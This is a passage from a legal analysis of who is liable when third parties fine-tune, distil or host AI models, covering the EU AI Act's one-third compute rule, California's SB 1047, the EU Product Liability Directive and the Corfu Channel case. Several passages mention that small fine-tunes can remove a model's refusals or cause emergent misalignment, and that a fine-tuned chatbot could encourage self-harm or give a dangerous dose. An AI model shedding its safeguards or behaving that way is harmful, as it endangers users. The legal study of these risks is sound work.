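The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which people use, and for the models inside them. Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as one that sorts job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives a high-risk purpose to a system that had none. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or purpose.

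A company can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what a model is used for, without changing the model itself. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a company that builds a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chat system. CERRE finds the answer less clear if staff rank the candidates themselves and use the chatbot only to summarise CVs. Hacker and Holweg are stricter about screening, and argue that a personnel department that runs even a few candidates through ChatGPT makes its employer a provider, whether or not someone checks the results by hand. That seems right for screening, but extending it to every summary would turn a great many ordinary users into providers.

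The original provider must normally help its successor comply, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A prohibition in a licence therefore has a legal effect here that it mostly lacks under the effective control test.

Article 25 does not cover changes to general-purpose models. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that people may fine-tune such models "into new models", and recital 109 limits the resulting duties to the modification. Neither recital specifies when a modifier becomes a provider. Hacker and Holweg concede that one could read the Act as placing no duties on these modifiers, but they reject that reading because it would let someone fine-tune a very capable model on hate speech from 4chan without anyone having to assess the result.

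### The one-third rule

The European Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this class. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of a significant change.

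Modifiers often don't know that figure. If they can't estimate it either, they use a fallback of a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same training data requires more computing on a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to change a model's systemic risk in ways that the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that the later stages of training may have taken 40% of the computing used for OpenAI's o1 model, so a wealthy modifier could plausibly reach the threshold one day.

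The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

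The word "indicative" leaves some room for a small modification with large effects to count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* leaves less room, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A modifier reading both would reasonably conclude that becoming a provider depends on passing that threshold.

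The European Commission does not seem to have revised the rule in 2026. Its web page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentions no new version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two conflicting 2026 dates for the guidelines, but it describes the 2025 threshold for general-purpose models. According to CERRE, separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities between companies were still in preparation in June 2026.

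### A worked example

For a standard language model, the Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is there because processing each token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how the parameter should change takes about four more.

For example, a developer might train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, about the same scale as Meta's Llama 3 70B. A modifier might then fine-tune it on 20 million tokens, roughly the length of 150 novels.

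- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24 operations
- Fine-tuning: 6 × 70 billion × 20 million = 8.4 × 10^18 operations

The fine-tuning is 250,000 times below the threshold. Since both calculations use the same number of parameters, the threshold is effectively a third of the tokens the original developer trained on, or 5 trillion in this case. Even the 300 million tokens that O'Brien's team used to try to restore dangerous knowledge to its filtered models are almost 17,000 times below that. Yet fewer than 100 examples have sometimes been enough to undo a model's safeguards.

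The fallback can, oddly, make a modifier a provider only because the original developer kept its training compute secret. Suppose a modifier trains the same model on 100 billion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^22 operations. That is one-fiftieth of the real threshold but above the fallback of 3.3 × 10^22, so the modifier becomes a provider if the developer has not disclosed the original training compute and the modifier cannot estimate it. The developer could prevent this by publishing that figure.

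### Who has duties in the EU

A modifier that crosses the threshold has fewer duties than a developer that trains a model from scratch. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

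When a modification falls below the threshold, only the original developer has a provider's duties, and those duties apply to its own model. If that model has systemic risk, the developer must assess and reduce the risk for as long as the model is in use. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects that can spread from one company to the next, so the developer of an open model could hardly ignore how easily other people can remove the model's refusals. But it does not have to assess each derivative separately.

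The 70-billion-parameter model in the example was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so the Act does not presume that it has systemic risk. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, though a free and open-source release removes most of the documentation duties. None of these duties requires the developer to make the model safe. If a stranger fine-tunes it to write scam messages, the rules on general-purpose models do not require anyone to test or fix the result.

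Some models are too small for even these duties to apply. GPT-J, the model behind GPT-4chan, has about 6 billion parameters and was trained on about 402 billion tokens, which took roughly 1.5 × 10^22 operations. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10^23 operations. If the rules had applied in 2022, probably neither EleutherAI nor Yannic Kilcher would have counted as the provider of a general-purpose model.

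The threshold does not apply to changes made by the original developer or on its behalf. These count as further development of the same model, however large they are. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the final guidelines made this explicit after a public consultation. A contractor's fine-tuning (arrangement 5) therefore remains the developer's responsibility, much as it would under the rule on instructions in international law.

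The position of a hosted customer (arrangement 3) is less certain. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding who has modified a model through a hosted service. A regulator could therefore treat the customer's fine-tuning as a change by the host, subject to the host's own duties. The international tests favour treating it as the customer's act, because a host can keep the weights without directing the customer's project. Both answers can be right, since a regulator is concerned with who can test and correct the model, while attribution depends on whose act the fine-tuning was.

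Hacker and Holweg explain that the draft guidelines would also have made a modifier a provider if its work took the combined computing past 10^25 operations for the first time. The final guidelines omit this rule. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^23. The total exceeds the limit, but the modifier has added only about 2%. Under the final one-third rule, neither company would have the systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission relied on its broader test of significant change. Companies could therefore avoid these duties by dividing the training between them.

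### SB 1047 and "covered model derivatives"

SB 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm" by the model and by its "covered model derivatives". These derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies that someone had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Critical harm meant disasters such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

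Under SB 1047, a modifier that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. For an original model at the bill's minimum size of 10^26 operations, that compute threshold is close to the EU's, which is a third of the original model's compute, or about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. For a larger original model of 10^27 operations, the EU threshold rises to about 3.3 × 10^26, while California's would have stayed at 3 × 10^25.

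The more important difference concerns modifications below the threshold. Under SB 1047, if a stranger had removed a covered model's refusals with 8.4 × 10^18 operations, the original developer's duty of care would have extended to the modified model. Like the duty to prevent in the Srebrenica judgment, this duty concerned the developer's own conduct rather than responsibility for the stranger's acts. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies and derivatives they controlled, so developers of open-weight models would not have had to be able to shut down copies outside their control.

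Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models, and that the bill would punish them unfairly and harm open-source work. SB 1047 would have required only reasonable care to prevent disasters, so her objection is weaker than it would be against a duty to guarantee the safety of every derivative. Although a developer can't predict who will modify its model, it can test whether removing the refusals makes the model useful for building a weapon, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. Uncertainty about what a court would consider reasonable was still a real problem, especially for a company planning to publish weights that it could never withdraw.

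Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, mainly because he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. California's later law on frontier models, SB 53 of 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no counterpart to SB 1047's duty of care over derivatives.

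### Measuring the effect of a modification

The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two ways to measure the behaviour itself instead.

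The method they prefer scores each model in four broad areas of ability and adds up the absolute differences. If the original scores 3, 4, 2 and 5, and the modified version scores 3, 4.5, 2 and 4.5, the distance between them is 1. This measures broad changes in what a model can do, and regulators could use the same tests to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

The other method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It corrects for chance with a score called CAPA:

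CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If the original and the derivative agree 90% of the time and expected agreement is 60%, the score is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

The preferred method has a serious weakness for harmful derivatives. Removing a model's refusals may leave all four ability levels unchanged, because the model could already write malware before it stopped refusing to. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring tendencies to future work. Comparing individual answers would work better here if the questions included dangerous requests.

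Both methods also require someone to decide how much change is too much, which Pacchiardi and colleagues regard as a policy choice. They see a case for indicators that are easier to measure, such as compute, cost or the amount of data, but only after experiments show that these predict changes in behaviour. They also point out that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. This is a good reason to doubt a single compute threshold, since removing a safeguard may take very little compute.

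Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third compute threshold but also treat a modifier as a provider if a structured review revealed major new risks. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass the review, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Someone who disabled a model's refusals by changing its weights would usually become a provider, however little compute it took. The test also covers changes that involve no training, so connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files might make someone a provider, though connecting it to an ordinary company archive rarely would.

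This test handles the scam-writing derivative far better than the Commission's rule does. It requires more work, because every modifier would have to do at least a brief review, and "major" risk is harder to establish than a number of operations. It would also do little about deliberate criminals, because they are unlikely to submit documentation to a regulator. Its main value would be to make legitimate businesses look for damage they did not intend. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in areas unrelated to the new data, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

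*Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model. Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes what the model does and which risks it carries. Zhang would base responsibility on each party's ability to control those changes. The proposal would impose a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, separate liability for the data, and an objective test of whether someone should have foreseen the new capabilities. It would also require companies to disclose risks and keep records.

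As with the EU ban on undressing apps, responsibility is hard to assign when a modifier only uncovers an ability that the original developer had barely hidden. Both parties had control, at different times, so a rule based only on the fine-tuning would leave out the developer's part.

Williams and colleagues consider who should have these duties. Regulating modifiers would reach the people who make the changes, but they are numerous and vary widely, and heavy rules could discourage useful work. Governments could instead require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for instance by restricting which changes people can make. They could also rely on voluntary guidance and clearer negligence law. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and think rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable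 level.

That combination seems better than either the EU rule or SB 1047 alone. The original developer is the only party who can act before a stranger downloads the weights, so it should have to prepare for predictable modifications. A business that adds a new danger knows more about its data and customers than the developer does, so it should have to check the modified model even if the fine-tuning was cheap.

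### Distillation

A company can also copy much of a model's behaviour without having its weights. In distillation, it sends many questions to a "teacher" model, collects the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student may gain many of the teacher's abilities at a small fraction of the cost, but it may not refuse the requests that the teacher refuses.

Hacker and Holweg generally treat a distilled model as a new model, so the company that trained it has a provider's full duties instead of the limited ones that apply to a modification. OpenAI, for example, suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. Hacker and Holweg argue that if DeepSeek did so, the resulting models were still its own new models, even if they behaved much like OpenAI's.

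Pacchiardi and colleagues classify distillation as a kind of fine-tuning, which makes sense when the student starts from existing weights. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama 70B that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its own R1 model. Even if each example was 10,000 tokens long, the training would have covered only 8 billion tokens, about 1/600 of the amount at which the one-third rule would apply. By that measure the model was a lightly modified Llama, although its new behaviour came from DeepSeek, which had chosen the teacher, the data and the purpose.

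The Commission's method of counting compute favours distillation, because a developer does not have to include the compute used to train the teacher model. Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^22 operations, which is below the usual threshold for a general-purpose model, even if training its teacher took 10^26. The Commission can make exceptions for small models that turn out to be unusually capable. Hacker and Holweg would go further and presume that a student is as capable as its teacher unless there is evidence to the contrary.

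When someone distils a model without permission, the teacher model's developer is even further removed from the result than a developer of open weights is from a stranger's derivative. It did not release the weights, and its terms may forbid the copying. Under the international tests, training the student model is clearly not the developer's act. In American product liability, the student looks less like a product containing the developer's component and more like the generic drug whose maker copied another company's label. Permission to distil the model would make little difference.

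The developer may still have a duty of its own. It runs the teacher on its own servers, so it can watch for a customer who sends millions of systematic questions. If it noticed someone extracting detailed knowledge of pathogens and did nothing, a claimant could criticise that failure without proving that the student was the developer's model. The case would be much weaker if the customer had trained the student to write advertisements and someone else later used it for fraud.

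### Fines and compensation

A fine under the AI Act does not compensate the people who were harmed. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, so those people can still sue a modifier whose change is 250,000 times below the threshold, or an original developer that has met all its duties as a provider.

Hacker and Holweg expect national courts to use the AI Act's duties as a guide to what a careful company would have done. In some countries, including Germany, a person can also claim damages when someone breaks a law that exists to protect individuals, and Hacker and Holweg think the AI Act is such a law. A company that becomes a provider may therefore face private claims as well as fines. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it, which leaves most of these questions to national law.

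A German case shows how a company's duty can grow with its knowledge. Google's autocomplete had added defamatory suggestions to people's names, generated automatically from what other users had typed. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable if it failed to act once it knew of them. Hacker and Holweg would apply the same principle to generative AI, including to companies that fine-tune models. They would expect each company to do what is reasonable given its control over the system.

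Product liability law has its own concept of substantial modification, and Hacker and Holweg want courts to align it with the AI Act's. That would be reasonable if courts adopted Hacker and Holweg's consequence-based test. But under the one-third rule, a company could fine-tune a medical model on 20 million tokens of bad advice and not count as having substantially modified it.

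## The EU Product Liability Directive: changes within the manufacturer's control

From December 9, 2026, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) lets people in the EU claim compensation for injuries caused by defective software without proving that anyone was careless. Roughly, the manufacturer stays responsible for changes to the product that it made or approved. A business that makes a major change without that approval becomes a manufacturer itself.

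### When the new rules apply

The 1985 directive still governs products that companies placed on the EU market, or first put into service there, before December 9, 2026. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, so that release stays under the old rules, though lawyers disagreed about whether those rules covered software. If a company substantially modifies gpt-oss in 2027 and sells the modified model, the new rules treat it as a new product with its own ten-year period for claims.

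Victims will sue under national laws, which member states must bring into line with the directive by December 9. Those laws may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the directive, except where it allows. Germany's parliament passed its act on October 8 and the government published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a blog post by an Austrian communications specialist who builds software. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the act Germany's first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. Austria still had only a ministry's draft on December 4. Until Austria passes a law, its courts must interpret the existing one in line with the directive as far as they can, which may not bring in every new rule.

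### What counts as control

Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it modifies the product, adds a component or supplies an update, or if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so. It also has control if it can supply software updates or upgrades, directly or through another company.

This test is much easier to meet than the international ones, because an unused ability to send an update is enough, whereas the United States' unused power over the contras was not. But it makes the manufacturer liable for less: only the damage that a defective product causes, rather than everything the modifier does.

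The two kinds of control, consenting to a change and being able to send updates, can conflict. Suppose a repair shop rewrites a phone's software without the maker's permission, while the maker can still send updates. If being able to send updates put every change within the maker's control, the shop could never become a manufacturer, and the maker would be liable for work it had never approved. It makes more sense to assign responsibility for a modification based on consent, and to use the ability to update to determine how long the maker is liable for faults in its own software.

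The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), partly follows this approach. It makes anyone who substantially changes a product without the original maker's agreement, and then supplies it commercially, the manufacturer of the changed product, whether or not the original maker could still update it.

### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer

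Article 8(2) of the directive treats as a manufacturer anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially. This can include a company that gives away a modified chatbot to attract customers, since the modifier doesn't have to charge for the product, but it excludes hobbyists with no commercial purpose.

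Product safety law sets the threshold for when a modification is substantial. Hacker and Holweg argue that for AI the relevant law is the AI Act, because it is more specific than the EU's general rules on consumer products. If no safety law sets a threshold, the directive's own test applies. The modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk.

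The foresight requirement could have a perverse effect. A careful developer will write in its risk assessment that people are likely to remove its model's refusals. Under the fallback test, removing them might then not count as a substantial modification, and the modifier would not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2). The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, are more flexible. Under recital 39 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a change to the product's risk profile is enough, whether or not the manufacturer foresaw it. A court could use the recital to avoid the perverse effect, although the article's wording weighs against this.

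A modifier that is treated as a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part it did not affect. This defence works well for a car with a new engine, but fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model, so the modifier may struggle to identify an unaffected part. It would do better to show that the original model makes the same mistake.

The original developer can also be liable as the maker of a component. If another company builds the model into its own product, and a defect in the model makes that product defective, the victim can sue both companies. The developer has a defence if the defect resulted from the design of the other company's product or from that company's instructions. The rule resembles the part of the component-parts doctrine that Judge Conway applied to Google, but the victim would not have to show that the developer took part in the integration.

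### Defects that arise after release

The original developer's most natural defence is Article 11(1)(c), under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. A developer would argue that its model was safe at that point and became dangerous when someone else retrained it.

Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software, from a digital service on which the product depends, from a lack of updates needed for safety, or from a substantial modification, "provided that it is within the manufacturer's control". The word "it" most naturally refers to the cause of the defect. On that reading, a developer would keep the defence if the defect came from a modification it had never agreed to.

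The German bill is less clear. It removes the defence if the manufacturer has any recognised form of control and the defect comes from a substantial modification, without requiring that the manufacturer controlled that modification. Taken literally, a developer that could still update its model would lose the defence even if someone else had altered the model without its knowledge. Since national law is not allowed to be stricter than the directive, German courts should probably not read the bill's wording literally.

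### Other people's acts

Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security weakness in a product. Unlike in American negligence law, even an unforeseeable crime would not relieve the manufacturer of liability if the product was defective and the defect helped cause the damage.

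However, Article 13 does not make a safe product defective. A person harmed by a derivative model must still show that the original model lacked the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A claimant could argue that easily removed refusals are like a security weakness, and could add that courts must consider a product's ability to acquire new features after release. The developer would reply that this provision is about products that keep learning by themselves. It could also point out that foreseeable use includes only misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a child's mistake or a machine operator's lapse of concentration, which are quite different from retraining a model to defraud pensioners.

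The claimant's argument is much stronger when the modifier meant no harm. If a shop trains a model on its customer emails and the model then starts encouraging self-harm, the original model has failed during the kind of use for which its developer offered it. A warning in the documentation would not be enough, because under the recitals a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing its dangers. The developer also could not easily plead ignorance, because the directive excuses a defect only if it could not have been discovered with the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the developer knew.

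### Whether a licence to modify counts as consent

Nearly every open-weight model comes with a licence that lets people modify it. If that permission counts as consent, every lawful modification is within the original developer's control. The developer would then lose the defence that a defect arose later, and the modifier would not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2).

The wording of Article 4(5) supports this reading. A manufacturer has control when it "authorises or consents to" a modification, and a licence that lets people modify a model authorises modification in the ordinary sense of the word. Meta goes further and encourages people to fine-tune Llama.

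Under Recital 18, however, a manufacturer does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it. The recital's examples of consent are more specific. In one, the maker of a smart home appliance agrees that another company will supply the appliance's updates. By analogy, a general licence permits everyone to modify the model without approving what any particular modifier does.

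But the recital covers only integrating and connecting components, while Article 4(5) mentions modification separately. A claimant could argue that the legislators deliberately left modification out of the recital. An open licence also gives permission to modify the model, rather than merely not prohibiting it, and without that permission the modifier might be infringing the developer's rights.

Rimkutė (2026), in *The Regulatory Function of the New Product Liability Directive*, explains that recitals do not bind courts but can settle the meaning of an ambiguous article if the recital itself is clear. Recital 18 is not clear about modification, so it cannot settle this dispute alone. Rimkutė would also have courts consider how an interpretation affects future behaviour when a rule serves an aim such as innovation or the reuse of products. That favours the developer, because manufacturers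 would permit fewer changes if they were liable for every one they permitted. However, Rimkutė gives more weight to protecting injured people, an aim stated in the directive's binding text.

Hacker and Holweg conclude that the original provider is not liable for faults that come solely from the modification. They assume in a footnote that the provider no longer has any control over the modified model, which is the point in dispute. Januschewsky, who is not writing as a lawyer, expects anyone who alters an open-source project and sells it to customers to count as a manufacturer.

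In *Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025), a comment on an early draft of the German bill, the digital trade association Bitkom objected to the word "Einverständnis" (agreement), which is not a defined legal term. Bitkom feared an even broader idea of consent, under which a modifier could escape liability by arguing that the manufacturer had known of the change and tolerated it. The manufacturer would then be liable. Bitkom asked for the directive's own words instead, but the government kept "Einverständnis" in its bill.

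A general licence should not count as consent to every modification made under it. Otherwise Article 8(2) would hardly ever apply to openly licensed models, although fine-tuning them is one of the most common ways to modify a product. Consent should require the developer to approve a particular modification, or at least a defined kind of modification by a known partner. Courts could still decide otherwise, and a cautious developer of open weights should plan for that.

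The dispute matters little when a modifier breaks the licence. If the licence forbids fraud and someone builds a fraud tool, the developer has not authorised that modification on either view. The difficult cases are lawful projects that cause unintended harm.

### Open weights and the ability to supply updates

A host clearly has the second kind of control, because it can update the model on its own servers. As long as the host keeps that ability, courts will judge the product's safety as of when it leaves the host's control, not as of its release date.

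A developer of open weights can publish a corrected version too. Article 4(5) requires only an ability to supply updates, not to install them, and the maker of an ordinary computer program has this ability even though users must install the updates themselves. The developer may therefore keep some control over its own published model. It is much more doubtful that the developer can update someone else's fine-tuned version, because whoever made that version would usually have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected weights.

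The recitals also exempt a manufacturer from liability for a missing security update if supplying or installing it is beyond the manufacturer's control, for instance because the owner ignored it. The directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous fault and did not may have to pay for the damage. Bitkom wanted German law to state that control ends, at the latest, when the manufacturer discontinues the software, but the government's bill does not include this.

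A host can therefore be liable for dangers that appear years after release, while a developer that published its weights can argue that the model left its control at release. This only partly restores the incentive to give up control, because the developer remains liable, generally for ten years, for defects the model had at that point.

### Free models and bare weights

According to Rimkutė, the directive's exclusion of non-commercial open-source software gives up some protection for victims to encourage innovation. The recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Non-profit organisations generally benefit from the exclusion. Supply is commercial if the software is provided for a price, or in return for personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving security or compatibility.

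A university that publishes a model under an unrestricted licence is therefore probably exempt. If a company builds a product on that model, a person harmed by the product can sue the company for the model's defects, but not the university. Meta is less likely to be exempt. Its licence restricts how people may use Llama, so Llama may not be free and open-source software in the directive's sense. Meta is also a business, and the directive covers products that a company gives away in the course of its business. Januschewsky tentatively takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website.

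It is also unclear whether weights alone are a product. The directive covers software, and the recitals name AI systems as an example but do not mention models. The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of e-books, and "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that a file of numbers is only information until someone adds a program to run it. A claimant could reply that a computer executes weights, whereas people read e-books, and that the recitals say software can cause damage through its execution. Hacker and Holweg assume that the directive covers models.

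Whether the weights are a product by themselves matters less when a company builds them into an app. A component can be "any item, whether tangible or intangible", so the developer could be liable as a component maker either way.

### Which harms the directive covers

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Claimants can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income.

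Many harms from derivatives fall outside this list. Someone tricked by a chatbot into transferring their savings has suffered a purely financial loss, which does not qualify. Sexual images of a real person violate her privacy, but she can claim only if they also cause a harm on the list, such as a medically recognised psychological illness. Discrimination does not qualify either. For these harms, victims depend on other national laws, which often require proof of fault.

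The withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant to make some of those claims easier to prove. The European Parliament argued over it again in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Socialist and Green members wanted new liability rules, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the AI Act provides no compensation, so it cannot fill this gap.

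### Disclosure and presumptions

The claimant must normally prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it. The defendant usually holds the evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it has. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets.

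The directive's rules on disclosing evidence apply between the parties to a lawsuit, and national law governs evidence held by third parties. A victim who sues only the modifier may therefore find it hard to obtain the original developer's test results, which is a practical reason to sue both.

Article 10 lets the court presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it had to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the damage is typical of an established defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.

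The most important presumption for AI applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then needs to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage. The recitals mention machine learning as an example and do not require the claimant to explain how an AI system works internally. The defendant can rebut each presumption.

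This stops short of reversing the burden of proof, because the claimant must still establish a likelihood, and the recitals expressly say that the aim is to avoid a reversal. Hacker and Holweg go too far in calling it a far-reaching reversal, as did Bitkom in fearing that it would be one in practice. It still greatly helps a victim who has only a saved conversation and a hospital record, but it cannot show whether a likely defect came from the original model or the fine-tuning.

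### One overdose under three arrangements

Suppose that in 2027 a woman asks a medical chatbot how much of a painkiller she can safely take. It recommends twice the safe dose, and she damages her liver by taking it. A company developed the original model and released it commercially in early 2027, and someone else fine-tuned it to make the chatbot. The original model answers the same question correctly. The error came from fine-tuning on unreliable forum posts, which was a substantial modification.

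If a stranger downloaded the weights under a general licence and sells the chatbot as an app (arrangement 1), the stranger is liable as a manufacturer. The developer can use its defence about later defects, unless the court treats the licence as consent. Even then, despite Bitkom's concern, the stranger would probably still be liable, because anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name is a manufacturer regardless of Article 8(2). If the stranger is a hobbyist who gives the chatbot away, the woman has no claim against them under the directive, and whether she has one against anyone else may depend on the meaning of "consent". If the seller is anonymous and she cannot identify another responsible company in the EU, she can ask a shop that distributed the app to name such a company or the shop's own supplier. If the shop does not do so within a month, it is liable itself.

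If the developer hosted the fine-tuning (arrangement 3), it is in a much worse position and would probably lose its defence, even though the customer chose the data and neither international test of control would attribute the customer's project to the host. The developer authorised the modification by accepting the job, and arguably performed it, since the training ran on its servers. If it also tested the finished model before allowing the customer to use it, it approved that specific derivative. Article 4(5) requires consent to the modification, not knowledge of the defect, so the developer could lose its defence even if the tests did not cover medicine doses. The customer is probably liable as well if it sells the chatbot as its own product. If the woman recovers everything from the developer, the developer can seek a contribution from the customer. Under the German bill, their shares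 would depend mainly on who contributed more to the damage.

A developer that paid a contractor to do the fine-tuning (arrangement 5) has almost no grounds for disputing liability. It authorised the work, and the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes a company that has a product designed or made for it. If the contractor finished before the developer released the medical version, the defect was present at release, so the defence for later defects does not apply. Instructing the contractor to use only reliable medical sources would not protect the developer against the woman's claim, but it would help the developer recover the money from the contractor.

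## The Corfu Channel case (1949) and model records: how control and knowledge are proved

The overdose example assumed that the chatbot came from the developer's model, that the original model gave the right dose, and that everyone agreed who had ordered the fine-tuning. In a real dispute the injured woman would have to prove such facts, and most of the evidence would be in the defendants' files. The International Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in its first case, where one state had nearly all the evidence about a crime in its own waters.

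### The mines in Albanian waters

On October 22, 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in the channel between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Three weeks later the British navy swept the channel and cut loose 22 mines on the Albanian side. Britain sued Albania at the International Court of Justice, but *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the court's judgment, leaves open who laid the mines.

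Britain first accused Albania of laying the mines itself, but it offered almost no evidence, and Albania had no navy. Britain then argued that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's agreement. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two ships that left port a few days before the explosions. Britain also pointed to a treaty of friendship between Yugoslavia and Albania. The judges found that Kovacic's account did not prove where the mines ended up, and that an alliance does not show that the allies committed a crime together. They wanted more certainty for such a serious charge.

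Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The Court held that a state's control of its waters does not by itself prove that it knew of a crime there, or even that it should have known, and does not shift the burden of proof. But a state that has to explain what happened in its waters cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. Its exclusive control also often keeps the victim from obtaining direct proof, so the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt.

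Part of that evidence was Albania's own behaviour. Its coastal guns had fired towards British cruisers that May, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel. After the British sweep, Albania complained to the United Nations about the British ships but did not protest about the minefield, although laying it without Albania's permission would have seriously violated its sovereignty. Albania also did not set up an inquiry into the explosions, although Greece did so immediately.

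The other part of the evidence came from an experiment. In January 1949 experts appointed by the Court went to a monastery where Albania had kept a lookout post, and watched for a small, blacked-out motor ship on a moonless night. They heard its engine at 1,800 metres and saw the ship at 570. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and laying the minefield would have taken at least two hours. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

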